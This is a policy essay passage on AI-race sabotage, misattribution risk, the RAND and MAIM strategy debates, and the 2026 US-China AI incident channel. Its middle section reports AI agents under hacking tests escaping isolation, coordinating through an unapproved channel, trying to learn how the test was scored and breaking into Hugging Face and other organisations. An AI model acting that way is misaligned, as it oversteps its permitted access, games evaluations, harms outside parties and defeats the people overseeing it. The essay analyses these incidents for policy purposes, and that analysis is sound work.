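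The 20% failure rate is invented. Companies don't usually publish how often they abandon a large run, but Meta has published how often some of its runs stopped. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a run on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Only 47 of these interruptions were planned, so there were nearly eight unexpected ones a day. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time training, because software handled nearly all of the restarts. An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, used 992 chips and needed at least 35 manual restarts in about two months.

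A saboteur who caused one more interruption a day might therefore go unnoticed. Wrong results are harder to interpret. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip makes an error without reporting it. In their 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google's researchers expected such errors to affect training every week or two. An engineer who finds a wrong number from a chip therefore has good reason to blame the chip, but she has less reason to do so once officials have told her to expect sabotage.

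### Attacks that no government ordered

A government that finds an intruder in a laboratory's network might wrongly assume that another state sent it. In 2026, AI agents belonging to American companies broke into other organisations' computers without orders from any state.

The most serious attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. An independent METR investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying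 to learn how the test was scored.

Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers and seen hundreds of intruders working together, which would look like the work of an intelligence agency. American officials would have denied ordering the attack, but they would have done so even if they had ordered it. For the first nine days, they couldn't have given the true explanation because OpenAI didn't know it. If a Chinese training run had failed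 that week, Beijing would have had what looked like good evidence that the United States had sabotaged it.

A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency simulated a similar confusion. Participants first had to advise the president about a cyberattack. They didn't learn until the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. A president who had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong party.

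These incidents should make governments slower to blame each other for an intrusion, since they add an innocent explanation. But they also give a guilty government a better excuse. A state caught in a rival's data centre can now say that a company lost control of its AI agents, and the rival will know that this has happened before.

### Proposals for avoiding escalation

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the AI race as a game between the United States and China, and suggests that sabotage could become normal even though both would be better off without it. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but sabotage is the better choice for each, so they sabotage each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes the competition fiercer and less stable,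 even though repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this kind. The outcome depends on the values the model assigns to winning and losing, and nobody knows the real ones.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. These aims can conflict, because a state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to show that it means no harm. He therefore favours measures that serve one aim without undermining the others. Better attribution is the clearest example, because it would make retaliation more credible against a real attacker and less likely against an innocent suspect. He also advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. This advice is sensible, but he admits that AI companies attract investors by exaggerating it.

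Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Each side would promise not to attack the other's AI, watch the other's progress closely, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The largest part of the plan is preparing the whole of society, from strengthening cybersecurity to practising how to run essential services when computers fail. Mazarr expects most of the danger to come from a series of separate incidents, such as terrorists using AI or developers losing control of a model, which attacks on a rival's data centres wouldn't prevent. The attack on Hugging Face, a few months after he wrote, was an incident of this kind. But he admits that leaders might think differently if one great breakthrough suddenly brought the prospect of strategic defeat. Investing to keep up,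 as he advises, could also alarm the rival he wants to reassure.

Under the Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. A government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike first, and one that could absorb sabotage would have time to find out who was responsible before retaliating. But China might not believe the new defences were purely defensive, because a system that can stop Chinese missiles would also make it safer for the United States to attack China.

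Hendrycks and Khoja reply to their critics that the danger comes from the race itself. They say that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable", whether or not anyone knows about MAIM. They think MAIM should be compared with a world where states attack each other's projects without agreed rules. Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM with Hendrycks and Schmidt, is now taking part in the race as Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

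Other researchers agree that the race is dangerous but disagree about why. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) thinks the danger comes from a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. On this view, sabotage that slows a project could prolong the most dangerous period. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, thinks that speed itself causes disasters because competitors neglect safety and security. If he is right, a delay might be useful, provided that the developer didn't neglect them even more to catch up.

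The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja is persuasive if states would sabotage each other anyway, because rules and talks would then remove some of the causes of a wider conflict. It is weaker if most governments would otherwise leave foreign data centres alone, because announcing the threat would make every failed training run look more suspicious and might encourage officials to carry it out. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That effort led to a much larger war five months later.

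### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Everyone in this debate wants rivals to talk, and by late 2026 the United States and China had started. At a summit in Beijing in May, their leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in the United States in September. The two governments then announced they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called these "SI" incidents, for "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The name doesn't limit the talks to the kind of system MAIM is about.

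In a November speech, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of talks for 27 November.

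Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the Chinese account, which was vaguer, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both governments kept to the agreement, a human official could still order sabotage.

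The incident channel would be most useful for attacks that nobody ordered. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington would very much want to tell Beijing before it drew its own conclusions. But Washington could do so only after the company had noticed the break-in and reported it, so a delay like the week OpenAI needed in July would still be dangerous.

The channel would help much less with a failed training run. Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, but a guilty government would almost always deny it. If innocent governments always deny sabotage and guilty ones deny it 95% of the time, a denial lowers the 75% suspicion in the earlier example only to 74%. China would have to offer something harder to fake, such as help in tracing the intruder, but its intelligence services would be reluctant to provide it.

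The channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing had suspended a hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. More than a year later, the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since.
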